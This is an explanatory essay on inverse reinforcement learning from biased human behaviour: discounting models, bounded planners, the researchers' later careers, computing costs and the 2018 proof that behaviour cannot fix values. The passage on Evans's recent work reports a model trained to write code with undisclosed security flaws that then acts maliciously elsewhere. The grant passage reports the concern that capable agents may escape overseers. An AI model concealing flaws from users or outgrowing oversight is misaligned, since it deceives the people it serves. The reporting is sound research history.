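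The model also assumes that Alice's values are represented by her preference for the café at the start, not her preference for the donut at the door. Evans and colleagues use the undiscounted total, which is higher for the café, so stopping for the donut counts as a mistake. This fits the smoker, who regrets his choices. But another diner might set out with virtuous plans from habit and abandon them without regret. Her walk would be identical to Alice's, so the model would also treat her stop for the donut as a bias.

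### Procrastinators, hikers and other bounded planners

A companion paper by Evans and Goodman, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), applied the same method to other limits on planning. They wrote it for a NIPS workshop on bounded optimality, the study of the best decisions an agent can make with limited time or computing power.

In one of its examples, someone promises to comment on a friend's paper. She loses 1 unit of utility by doing the work, which takes a day. Once it is done, she gains R for each day left until the friend submits the paper. She also loses a tiny amount for each day she leaves the promise unfulfilled. An optimal agent either does the work promptly or never promises. A Naive agent may promise and then keep postponing the work, always intending to start tomorrow.

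With k = 1, she counts the burden of the work as 1 if she does it today, but only 0.5 if she does it tomorrow. Waiting also loses her one day's benefit, which she values today at R/2. She will therefore put the work off whenever R is below 1. If R is 0.5 and prompt comments would leave six days of benefit, she is giving up a total benefit of 3 to avoid a burden of 1.

Evans and Goodman had the observer see her promise to help and then do nothing for seven days. A model that assumes optimal planning infers that she cares little about helping and that her choices are very noisy, because an optimal agent would promise only if she intended to do the work. A model that allows for Naive discounting gives a higher and more accurate estimate of how much she cares. Its estimate is still low, though, because a week of inaction could also mean that she really is indifferent.

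In another example, John, a hiker, chooses a spectacular peak with a small risk of death over a safer one. If he weighs the risk perfectly, his choice implies that he values the view enough to justify the danger, and a greater danger implies that he values it more. But he may judge the climb by imagining how it would go a few times. If the risk is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them ends in death. The observer can then explain his choice by the small number of climbs he imagined.

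The paper also covers short-sighted agents. Some ignore all rewards beyond a certain time, while others count later rewards but ignore the value of information they would gain after a certain time. A diner of the second kind may keep returning to a familiar restaurant because she overlooks the value of finding a better one. An observer who assumes optimal planning will conclude that she expects little from the alternatives.

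Kumar reports that an observer who assumes optimality can make arbitrarily large errors in such everyday scenarios, and that one concise model can represent all these limitations. But the observer's hypotheses must include the relevant limitation, and in these examples the researchers put it there.

### Successors that each added one bias

Later researchers usually modelled one departure from the standard planner in more detail and tested it on larger problems. They could then collect data from people in realistic tasks, but most of their tests with people measured something easier than whether the inferred values were right.

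Anirudha Majumdar, Sumeet Singh and colleagues studied attitudes to risk in a 2017 conference paper. The extended version, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), replaces the usual assumption that people minimise their average cost with coherent risk measures, a family of rules for turning an uncertain cost into a single number. One of these rules averages only the worst outcomes. If a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, its average cost is 10 over all outcomes, 50 over the worst 20% and 100 over the worst 10%.

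Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. If the set contains only the true distribution, the person is neutral about risk, and larger sets make her more cautious. Such a set can also represent a dislike of unknown odds. People prefer to draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No change to the value of the prize explains both choices, because the distortion is in how people treat the probabilities.

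Singh and colleagues tested the model with ten people in a driving simulator. Each had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. The method could reproduce driving styles ranging from very cautious to risk-neutral, using about a minute of driving from each person. It predicted their behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible.

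The comparison concerned how people drove, and nobody checked whether the inferred costs matched what the drivers cared about. It is also unclear whether caution should count as a bias. Evans and colleagues infer Alice's discounting so that a helper can disregard it, whereas Singh and colleagues infer caution partly so that a machine can imitate it. A passenger who hates sudden braking probably wants the car to share her caution. But if she only overestimates the chance of a crash, a car less cautious than she is might serve her better.

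In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people who misunderstand the effects of their own actions. A player who thinks a spacecraft falls more slowly than it does will fire the engine too late and crash. Her actions might be close to optimal if the craft behaved as she expects, even though the crash looks like terrible planning.

Reddy and colleagues first observe a person performing tasks with known rewards. Since they already know what she wants, they can attribute any systematic error to her beliefs about how the world works. They then use these beliefs to interpret her behaviour when her goal is unknown. A single training task isn't enough, because they could explain any behaviour by supposing that she expects every action to take her straight to the goal. They therefore use several tasks, or assume that her beliefs are fairly close to reality.

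In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of agents with false beliefs, while the new method recovered them accurately. Another method, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than the new method. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

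They also ran a study in which 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. An assistant then used this inferred model of the game to work out where each player expected to go next, and chose the action that would take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

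This is good evidence that the assistance was useful, but only indirect evidence about the players' beliefs, which nobody could observe. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make landing easier whatever the players believed. Recovering rewards, the part that matters most for learning values, was tested only on simulated agents. It is hard to think of a training task for the smoker that involves the same temptation and has rewards known in advance.

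Hierarchical planning is another source of systematic error. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without considering a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. An observer could then wrongly conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. To avoid this mistake, *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models a planner that applies the Boltzmann rule to familiar routines, or "options", as well as to single actions. The observer sees only the actions, so it has to add up the probabilities of all the sequences of options that could have produced them.

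The first test used a simulated taxi driver on a grid of 25 squares. The driver knew how to reach certain places near the pick-up points, such as his workplace, and sometimes went through them even when this wasn't the shortest way. The observer had to infer which squares he could enter without penalty, out of about 6.7 million possible reward functions. Standard Bayesian IRL assigned a lower probability to the true reward function as it observed more journeys. After five journeys that probability was below 0.03, compared with 0.55 for the hierarchical method, even though the hierarchical method also had to infer the driver's routines.

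Cundy and Filan tested their approach on people using thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. The observer saw the first part of a player's path and had to distinguish the real target from a random article the same number of links away. Modelling routines such as "go to the United States page" raised accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

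Unlike the driving and landing studies, this test checked inferences about real people's goals against a known answer, because the game assigned each player a target. The gain was modest, and an earlier method with hand-designed features still did better. Cundy and Filan left out games in which the player used the back button, which would have complicated their model, but this removed many of the clearest examples of players correcting a mistake. The method would be hard to extend to ordinary life, because the number of possible sequences of routines grows exponentially.

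Researchers are still studying departures from optimal planning one at a time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a demonstrator who improves with experience. One version assumes only that she has "no regret", roughly meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

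A model with only one bias can misread behaviour that has another cause. *Measuring the Costs of Planning* (2020) proposes that people may neglect long-term consequences because looking further ahead takes more and more effort, and uses Bayesian IRL to measure how much effort planning seems to take for different people. Alice might stop for a donut because she hasn't thought about how she will feel afterwards, rather than because she discounts that feeling. A reminder at the door could be enough to get her to the café if she hasn't thought ahead, but if she is discounting, she already knows what she would be reminded of. An observer who considers only hyperbolic discounting would give her a high k in either case, and might correctly infer that she prefers the café but be wrong about how to help her get there if she hasn't thought ahead.

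## The researchers who moved from cognitive science to AI safety

Owain Evans and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who wrote the 2016 paper on Alice and Beth with Noah Goodman, came to the subject from MIT, where Joshua Tenenbaum's group had run the maze experiments. They began applying inverse planning to AI safety in 2015 and had largely moved on to other methods by 2018. Goodman remained at Stanford.

### Two early models of what other people want

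Evans trained in philosophy rather than psychology, finishing his PhD in 2015 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2020). While at MIT, he also co-wrote two papers with Tenenbaum on aspects of motivation that the maze studies had left out.

In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, modelled how people recognise that one agent is helping another. Someone who drags a branch off a path for a cyclist usually doesn't care about the branch. She wants the cyclist to get where he is going. The paper expresses this by putting one agent's reward inside another's:

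helper's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of the helper's action

The number ρ measures how much she cares about the other agent relative to her own effort. If clearing the path takes her 3 units of effort and benefits him by 1 unit, she does it only if ρ is above 3. If ρ is negative, she is a hinderer and benefits when he is worse off.

Ullman and colleagues showed twenty adults videos of a large and a small character in a maze that contained a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The large character could push both the boulder and the small character. The researchers stopped each of 24 scenarios at four points and asked whether the large character wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small one. The inverse planning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with people's answers, against 0.77 for a model that used ten visual cues, such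 as the distance between the characters. The gap is modest, but the cue model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted its weights to these same answers.

The formula describes an agent that benefits when someone else gets what they want, so it resembles a specification for a helpful machine. In the maze, however, the helper already knows what the small character wants, which is what value learning is supposed to find out. Both characters also know the layout. Ullman and colleagues called this assumption a simplification, and Evans's later work on false beliefs dropped it.

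A year later, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum turned to the form of the reward function in *Learning Structured Preferences*. The value of a bicycle frame depends on whether someone has wheels, and the reverse is also true, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two she prefers. The paper borrowed three utility functions from economics for a bundle with quantities A and B of two goods. In each function, a weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the goods.

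In one of the paper's scenarios, John can book a holiday with either 5 days on the beach and 5 on a cruise, or 8 on the beach and 2 on a cruise. The table gives the value of each trip when α is one half.

| Relation between the goods | Utility | 5 beach, 5 cruise | 8 beach, 2 cruise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes (either will do) | αA + (1 − α)B | 5 | 5 |
| Complements (useless apart) | min(αA, (1 − α)B) | 2.5 | 1 |
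| Cobb–Douglas (better mixed) | A^α × B^(1 − α) | 5 | 4 |

An observer also knows that last year John chose 3 beach days and 4 cruise days over 4 beach days and 2 cruise days. If the two kinds of day are substitutes and John makes no mistakes, that choice shows only that α is below two thirds. He would still prefer the 8-and-2 trip if α is above one half. If they are complements, every α that fits last year's choice makes the even split better. The observer's prediction from the same choice therefore depends on the form they assume the reward takes.

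Bergen and colleagues asked 480 people questions like this. Participants treated complements differently from the other goods but showed no sign of distinguishing substitutes from Cobb–Douglas goods. Simple rules, such as copying the ratio in the earlier choice, tracked the answers about as well as the utility functions did, though the utility functions better captured how strongly people favoured one option. These results give at best partial support to the paper's hypothesis that people are "intuitive economists".

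Evans (2015) brought both subjects together in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. One chapter deals with false beliefs and time inconsistency, and another with combinations of goods. The 2016 paper is based only on the first, and gives each restaurant its own separate utility. Leaving out combinations can create apparent biases. A diner who alternates between the café and the donut shop because she likes variety is consistent over a week, but an observer who values each meal separately has to explain the alternation as noise or weakness of will.

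### The 2015 grant

In 2015 Evans became a postdoctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded him and Stuhlmüller $227,212 for a project called "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". According to the funder's record of the grant, *Inferring Human Values* (2023), they promised to develop algorithms that learn preferences from people who plan badly and act on impulse, test the algorithms on real-world data, and investigate whether the approach could enable an AI "to learn the entirety of human values".

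They delivered the algorithms quickly. Kumar reports that by September 2016 the project had produced the two papers on biased and bounded agents and most of an online textbook, agentmodels.org. All the agents in the papers were simulated, so neither paper included the promised tests on real-world data.

Evans's 2017 essay with Jacob Steinhardt comes closest, among his listed publications, to answering the question about all of human values. Its subtitle, "Obstacles to Inferring Preferences from Behavior", suggests a discouraging answer.

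By then the work had begun to change direction. Kumar lists two projects in progress in September 2016, neither about bias models. One was an attempt to predict the judgments people reach after long deliberation, using signals that are easier to collect. The other was about when occasional human feedback could keep a learning agent from taking catastrophic or irreversible actions. Both relied on people's judgments, whereas the earlier papers were attempts to infer people's wishes from their actions.

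Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from his planning errors appeared in 2017, too late to have prompted this change. Paul Christiano had argued in 2015 that everything depends on the error model, and he was directly involved in what came next.

### Ought and the turn to reasoning

Stuhlmüller's background was closer to psychology. According to Elicit's *Our team*, he did a PhD in cognitive science in Tenenbaum's group, worked as a postdoc with Goodman at Stanford, and co-created WebPPL, the language in which he and Evans wrote their simulated agents. By 2018 he had founded Ought, a non-profit that aimed to use machine learning to help people think. Christiano helped fund it and sat on its board with Evans.

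In the same year, the Future of Life Institute awarded Evans and Stuhlmüller a second grant, of $225,000. The abstract, in the institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), now lists inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches that are "arguably not safely scalable", because an agent may stop serving human interests once it can out-think its overseer. It instead proposes Christiano's amplification method, in which the overseer gets help from earlier versions of the AI and so, in theory, always stays ahead of the version he is checking.

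Ought used people in place of the AI to study whether this could work. In the set-up Stuhlmüller described in a May 2018 talk, a user receives a question and perhaps 15 minutes to work on it. He can take notes, reply, or send sub-questions to other users, who see only what he passes on. To multiply two large numbers, for example, he might split the problem into smaller multiplications, send each to someone else and add up the results. The hypothesis of "factored cognition" is that hard questions can be broken down in this way. If they can, a machine could learn to imitate each small step and then answer questions too large for any one person.

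This replaces the problem of modelling human error with that of capturing a way of reasoning that people would endorse. Stuhlmüller said he wanted to capture this rather than their everyday reasoning. He hoped to "punt" on value learning where possible, by building systems that are as uncertain about values as people are. In the smoker's case, the data would be the steps in his reasoning about whether to smoke, written down when he had no cigarettes within reach, so nobody would need to infer his discount rate from his smoking.

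But people can also reason badly when they deliberate, and someone still has to decide which steps deserve endorsement. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that a chain of human-endorsed steps is far from guaranteeing good behaviour. He also thought the method would struggle with problems that people solve only after building up concepts over a long time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Understanding one's own values may well require the same slow build-up of concepts.

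The practice of representing thinking as an explicit program, which is part of probabilistic programming, carried over from the cognitive science. Stuhlmüller's talk gives examples of users carrying out probabilistic and causal reasoning by passing questions to one another. He accepted that these procedures could take more work than anyone could do, provided each step was correct, because machine learning would later approximate them. The agents of 2016 were also explicit programs, but they reproduced human errors, while the procedures at Ought were meant to show how people could reason well.

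The new direction attracted more funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $525,000 for Ought in 2018, $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million after that. The total is nearly fourteen times the 2015 grant, although it supported a whole organisation rather than a single project.

The results were mixed. An attempt to predict people's slow judgments, which followed one of the 2016 projects, made little progress on the data the team had collected. Ought finished its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. In 2022 it still defended the underlying idea, arguing that designers should break long tasks into short ones that make sense independently, and collect human demonstrations and feedback for each (Ought, 2022). A machine would follow these demonstrations as examples, without inferring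 a reward function from them.

Stuhlmüller now runs Elicit, which helps researchers and analysts assemble evidence, mainly in the life sciences. In his Foresight Institute profile, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, he says he cares whether AI "will make us wise enough fast enough". The same concern was behind Ought, but it is very different from the problem of inferring what someone wants from the route he takes to lunch.

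### From human errors to the character of language models

Evans joined Ought as a research scientist in 2019 and spent part of that year as a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where he is still an affiliate. He then turned to language models. *TruthfulQA*, a test he published in 2021 with Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton, measured how often models repeat common human misconceptions, and the larger models of the time did worse. The result resembles the smoker's case because a system trained to predict what people write can learn their mistakes along with their knowledge. But researchers could check the models' answers against facts, which nobody can do with a reward function for human values.

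Evans now directs Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. In September 2025 his website listed his focus as deception, situational awareness and unexpected generalisation in AI systems. He has returned to a kind of psychology, since Filan (2025) introduced this work as research on the psychology of large language models.

Evans's best-known recent result faintly resembles inverse planning. In a more recent interview with Qureshi, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he describes training a model to write code with security flaws that it doesn't disclose to the user. The model then behaves maliciously on questions unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappears if the users in the training data ask for flawed code, say for a computer security class.

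Evans suggests that training fits a personality to the assistant's behaviour, and that a generally malicious character is more likely to begin with than one who is malicious only about code. He doesn't claim this is a full explanation. It loosely resembles the inferences people made in the maze studies, but it contains no planner or reward function, and nobody is using it to find out what people value.

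### A research programme or a set of skills

The early record suggests that these researchers carried a research programme into AI safety. Evans's thesis, the 2016 paper and the first grant share a question, a method and a programming language. Evans also brought new people into the programme. Daniel Filan worked on the textbook as his research assistant in 2016, and Evans mentored Chris Cundy in 2017. In 2018 Filan and Cundy published their own model of a biased planner, the one with the taxi driver and his familiar routines. By 2025 Filan was a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Cundy was a research scientist at FAR AI, a safety research organisation.

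After 2018, Evans and Stuhlmüller stopped trying to recover a reward function by modelling human error. They remained interested in the difference between what people do and what they would endorse on reflection, and they still tested ideas about reasoning on human participants. Psychologists had continued to work on the model of helping without Evans. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) combined experiments on ten-month-old infants with a Bayesian model to study how infants judge those who help and hinder others.

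The programme reached AI safety, but the two researchers who brought it there stopped working on it after about three years. They shared grants and an employer, so their careers are thin evidence about a whole field, and other researchers went on building bias models. The second grant's objection was that people may be unable to oversee an agent more capable than themselves. In the abstract, this objection applies equally to ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no model of human bias, so the researchers' departure should not be read as a judgement on bias models.

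## The computing cost of putting a planner inside the inference

Evans and Stuhlmüller tested their models of biased agents only on small problems, such as a walk past a few restaurants or a chore with a ten-day deadline, partly because the models need so much computing. To calculate how probable a walk is under one set of preferences and biases, an observer has to work out how an agent with those preferences and biases would plan. It then has to repeat this for every other set it considers.

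### An agent that calls a model of itself

The two researchers explained their methods in an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (agentmodels.org), which they wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. The book uses WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript, and readers can edit and run its examples in a web browser.

A program in such a language can draw values at random, and the programmer can impose a condition on the result. In one of the book's first examples, the program tosses three coins, and the condition is that exactly two land heads. WebPPL works backwards from that condition to compute a probability of two thirds that the first coin landed heads.

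An agent in WebPPL consists mainly of two functions. The first takes a state and gives each available action a probability according to the Boltzmann rule. The rule uses each action's expected utility, which the second function calculates. Expected utility depends on what the agent does next, so the second function calls the first. The two keep calling each other until time runs out or the agent reaches a final state.

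The agent's plan therefore contains a prediction of its own later choices, and a very small change to the code can bias that prediction. In the code that Evans and colleagues published in 2016, replacing d + 1 with 0 in one line turns the Naive agent into the Sophisticated one.

To infer preferences, the programmer writes another program around the agent. It draws a reward function, a discount rate k and a noise parameter β from the prior, builds an agent with those values, and conditions on the agent acting as the real one did. WebPPL then calculates the posterior. The programmer can add a new bias without deriving new equations, which makes the method convenient for trying out ideas, but each draw requires computing a complete plan.

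### Counting the planning problems

Planning for a single agent in a small world is manageable. The textbook describes an agent on a line of whole numbers who can step left, step right or stay put. Over ten steps, the agent has 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of actions, and a program that explores each one separately takes exponentially longer as the number of steps grows. Most of this work is repetition. For example, the agent can be back at the starting point after two steps in three ways, and it faces the same decision each time. If the program stores its answer for every combination of position and time left, a technique called memoization, it needs to compute only 100 answers.

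The observer has to repeat the planning for each candidate agent. An agent in the 2016 paper has five components: reward function, beliefs, type, k and β. If each were a single number with ten possible values, there would be 100,000 planning problems, which would take nearly three hours at a tenth of a second each. This undercounts the reward functions. The 2016 model gives each kind of restaurant an immediate reward and a delayed one, so three kinds need six numbers, and ten values for each would give a million reward functions before the observer considered any biases.

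The observer can avoid some of the repeated planning. Under the usual Boltzmann rule, the observer can use one plan for every β, but the agents of Evans and colleagues take into account the noise in their own later choices, so they need a separate plan for each β. Plans also depend on the environment rather than on the observed walk, so an observer can reuse them for any number of walks on the same grid but needs a new set for a different grid.

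Hyperbolic discounting makes each planning problem larger because an action's value depends on how far in the future it is. In the textbook's version of the restaurant problem, the agent can occupy 20 squares and has at most 11 steps, which gives 220 combinations of square and time left. Including up to 11 delays for each raises the maximum to 2,420 combinations.

Planning takes even more computation when the agent is uncertain, because he has to plan over beliefs as well as places. Suppose he can play two slot machines, each of which pays out with some unknown probability. In ten plays he could see 4^10, or about a million, different histories of machines chosen, wins and losses. The order of the results doesn't matter, so these histories lead to only 286 different beliefs, but with five machines there are 92,378. According to the textbook, the time needed to solve such problems exactly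 grows exponentially or worse with their size. Memoization helps, but some problems that take a few lines to describe are still impossible to solve optimally in practice.

Evans and colleagues kept the calculation exact by replacing each continuous quantity with a short list of values and going through every combination. This was sensible for a paper about what the model implies, because approximation errors could not be confused with the effects of a bias. The textbook's procrastination example is even smaller, with eight possible rewards for finishing the task, five noise levels and five discount rates, which make 200 candidates. It fixes the unpleasantness of the work in advance and leaves out Sophisticated agents.

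The book never gave readers a way to scale this up. Two planned chapters on inference techniques remained stubs. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, and the book's examples run on a 2019 build that the maintainers deliberately froze.

### Sampling a few candidates

An observer can avoid examining every candidate by starting with one and proposing a small change to its parameters. It then solves the planning problem for the new candidate and compares how well the two explain the behaviour. If the new candidate is more probable, the observer moves to it. If it is a third as probable, the observer moves with a probability of one third. After enough steps, the share of time spent on each candidate approximates its posterior probability.

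Each proposal requires one planning run, so 5,000 proposals would need 5,000 runs instead of 100,000, and a sixth parameter would not automatically multiply the work by ten. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL already used a version of this method. It changed the rewards in small steps, so the previous plan was usually a good starting point for the next one. Steinhardt and Evans note that most work on IRL relies on some approximation, because computing optimal policies and averaging over reward functions are both hard.

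An observer using sampling can't be sure it has considered every explanation. This matters more when the candidates include biases. Alice's stop at the donut shop makes sense if she is Naive or if her choices are extremely noisy, but a mixture of moderate noise and mild discounting may explain it badly. An observer that moves in small steps could settle on one explanation and take a very long time to find the other. Sampling also doesn't shorten each planning run, so if a run took an hour, 5,000 in sequence would take about seven months.

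### Predicting behaviour without a planner

A neural network can avoid planning during inference if it has already learned how agents behave. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network called ToMnet to predict what simulated agents would do next from observations of their behaviour. One part of the network summarises an agent's past behaviour as its "character", another summarises its current mental state, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do.

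ToMnet first learned to predict simple agents that could see the whole grid. The researchers then gave it agents trained by reinforcement learning, some of which could see only part of their surroundings. ToMnet received no label for the kind of agent, so it had to infer this from the agent's past behaviour. Once the network is trained, each new prediction takes little computation.

However, *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists the large amount of training data that ToMnet needs as one of the network's limitations, although it also reports that the network generalised well to new kinds of agent. A successor, ToMnet+, used agents' past movements to infer their social ties, and predicted with over 80% accuracy where an agent wanted to go.

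For learning values, the greater loss is that the model no longer separates the reward from the planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues intended their model to work without this separation. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes their view that such a model "should make little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure", just as people understand one another without modelling each other's neurons. A network like this could learn that the smoker smokes every evening without representing whether he wants to.

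Researchers could instead train a network to output the agent's reward function. They would need examples with known rewards, which in practice means simulated agents, and they would have to decide how the simulated agents plan. The bias model would then be built into the training data, and the computation needed to run it would happen before the inference instead of during it. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner as well, using value iteration networks, whose structure imitates a planning algorithm.

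### Assuming that people also plan cheaply

Optimal planning is demanding for people too, so a realistic model of a person may take less computing to run than an optimal one. The textbook makes this point about agents that look only a few steps ahead. Such an agent makes a new short plan at every step and considers only the situations it gets close to. Like a Naive hyperbolic discounter, it concentrates on the near future and keeps revising its plans, but a short horizon usually reduces computing, while hyperbolic discounting increases it.

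Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used this idea in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). They modelled a person who searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out what she has found, and then searches again. Suppose a woman walks to a locked door, discovers she needs a key, and goes back for it. An optimal planner would have fetched the key first, so an observer who assumes she is noisily rational has to treat her walk to the door as a series of random errors. The limited-search model can explain the same walk as the first part of an incomplete plan, if her search stopped before it reached the lock.

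Their observer keeps a limited set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and part of a plan. When the woman takes another step, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. The observer extends the plans only as far as it needs to, so it never has to plan for every state in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the method can infer goals even from very poor behaviour, including backtracking and mistakes that make the goal impossible to reach. However, the answer is only approximate, and the observer can lose the correct hypothesis if early evidence counts against it.

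Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, went further and inferred how much computing each person does. They assume that people choose by running an algorithm that improves its answer with each round, and they infer the number of rounds, or budget, together with the person's goals. The algorithm has an answer after every round, so a single run of 50 rounds is enough to predict what the person would do with any budget up to 50.

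A limited planning budget also leads to different predictions from random noise. Suppose a chess player captures a pawn and loses her queen three moves later. If she looked only two moves ahead, the capture may have been the best move she could find. Under the Boltzmann rule, the capture is an unlikely mistake, and any other move that loses as much is equally probable.

The model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models in three tasks: inferring people's destinations from their routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets also correlated with the skill of players and the difficulty of tasks. These results are useful evidence that the budget measures something about how people think. They are weaker evidence about values, because chess players normally want to win and because the budget didn't improve every result.

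### Letting a language model do part of the work

All of these methods still need a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) deals with problems where the list is too long to go through. In one of its tasks, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer has to guess it. If the block "i" is already on top of "n", that suggests "pink". The observer uses such cues to propose a few goals and checks them by inverse planning. To save more time, it updates its earlier estimates of each action's value after every move instead of starting again. It can't infer a goal that none of the cues suggests.

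Language models can supply suggestions of this kind in much messier situations, and they can also turn an ordinary description into a problem that a planner can solve. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) used one to translate a written account of someone's surroundings and actions into a formal planning language. A conventional search algorithm then finds the lowest-cost route to each possible goal, and the Boltzmann rule turns the costs into probabilities. The search covers only the situations that come up in the account, so planning takes relatively little computation.

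The paper acknowledges that this model leaves out the forms of irrationality that Evans and colleagues had studied, and defends the Boltzmann rule as a common choice that can handle unsystematic errors. Planning with less computation had made it possible to interpret written stories, but the planner was still the one from the maze experiments.

A language model could also replace the planner, by directly estimating how likely someone with a given goal is to take a particular action. The observer could then consider many more candidate goals. But the estimate would draw on what people have written about one another, so it would probably reproduce their mistakes, just as a model of the observers in the maze studies would reproduce those observers' mistakes.

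### Would cheaper planning have been enough?

Computing demands were a serious obstacle to realistic tests, but they were not the main obstacle to learning values. The planning problems in the procrastination example in agentmodels.org are tiny, yet its two models make very different predictions. With two days left, the model that assumes optimal planning gives the procrastinator a 0.005 chance of doing the task at the last minute, while the model that allows for Naive discounting gives a chance of about 0.2.

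The first model has only 40 candidates, and the program solves the planning problem exactly for each one. Its answer is poor because none of the candidates procrastinates, so a faster computer would not improve it.

The researchers knew to include procrastination, but in other cases nobody knows what to include. Steinhardt and Evans describe a man who keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them. In the standard model of an agent with uncertain beliefs, the agent has a perfect memory, so an observer using it might infer that the man likes resetting passwords. They also describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow is evidence of his values depends on mental processes that the observer can't see, but any program that labels it as an action already treats it as evidence.

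With faster planning, researchers could have tried hundreds of bias models on real behaviour and discarded the bad ones. This would have been valuable, and exact enumeration on a grid made it impossible, which is the best argument for blaming computation. But someone still has to write the models. *What are biases, anyway?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports many ways to build toy agents with biases, none of which seems very general, because the word "bias" covers several kinds of object. Hyperbolic discounting changes the weight of a reward, forgetting changes a belief, and a short horizon changes the planning procedure, so an observer can't cover them all by adding a few more values to each parameter.

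Computing requirements also affected which human errors were attractive to model. Limited search explains some mistakes and also saves computing, so it suits larger problems. The textbook, however, distinguishes limits on time and memory, which any agent would face, from biases that lead people astray even when the problem is easy to compute. Its example of the second kind is Fred, a smoker who knows the health risks, has tried to quit several times and has learned from experience what the cravings are like. A model that assumes he hasn't thought far enough ahead would need little computing, but it would be wrong about why he smokes.

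## The 2018 proof that behaviour and simplicity do not determine values

An observer could try to learn both the planner and the reward function from a person's behaviour, to avoid having to write models of the person's biases. Many pairs of planner and reward will fit the same behaviour. Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. In a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this rule fails here. Their conclusion depends on both a part they proved and a part they defended informally.

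### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's environment and his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise, so it has nothing left to learn by watching him. For simplicity, a policy assigns exactly one action to each state, and a reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, and the pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. A compatible pair is a decomposition of the policy because it splits the person's behaviour into what he wants and how he tries to get it.

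Requiring a planner and reward function to be compatible with the observed policy doesn't rule out any reward function. To prove this, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever its input. Then p(R) = π. For the smoker, this planner is a list of his habits. It includes an evening cigarette whether he wants to smoke, to quit or to become a concert pianist, so his evening smoking isn't evidence against any of these goals.

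Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner ignores its input. Its partner is a reward function that gives 0 to everything.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to anything else, so the greedy planner always picks what he does.
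- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, so this planner also picks what he does.

Suppose the smoker throws his cigarettes away every morning and smokes every evening. The table compares the degenerate pairs with the sensible pair, which fits human judgments about rationality.

| Pair | What he wants | His mistakes | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
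| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | None | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| Greedy planner, reward for what he does | To throw cigarettes away every morning and smoke every evening | None | Keep him to this routine |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for what he does | To do anything else | Everything he does | Stop him doing either |
| Sensible pair | To quit | Smoking in the evening | Help him quit |

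All four pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of it, however long, can favour one over another.

### No safe compromise

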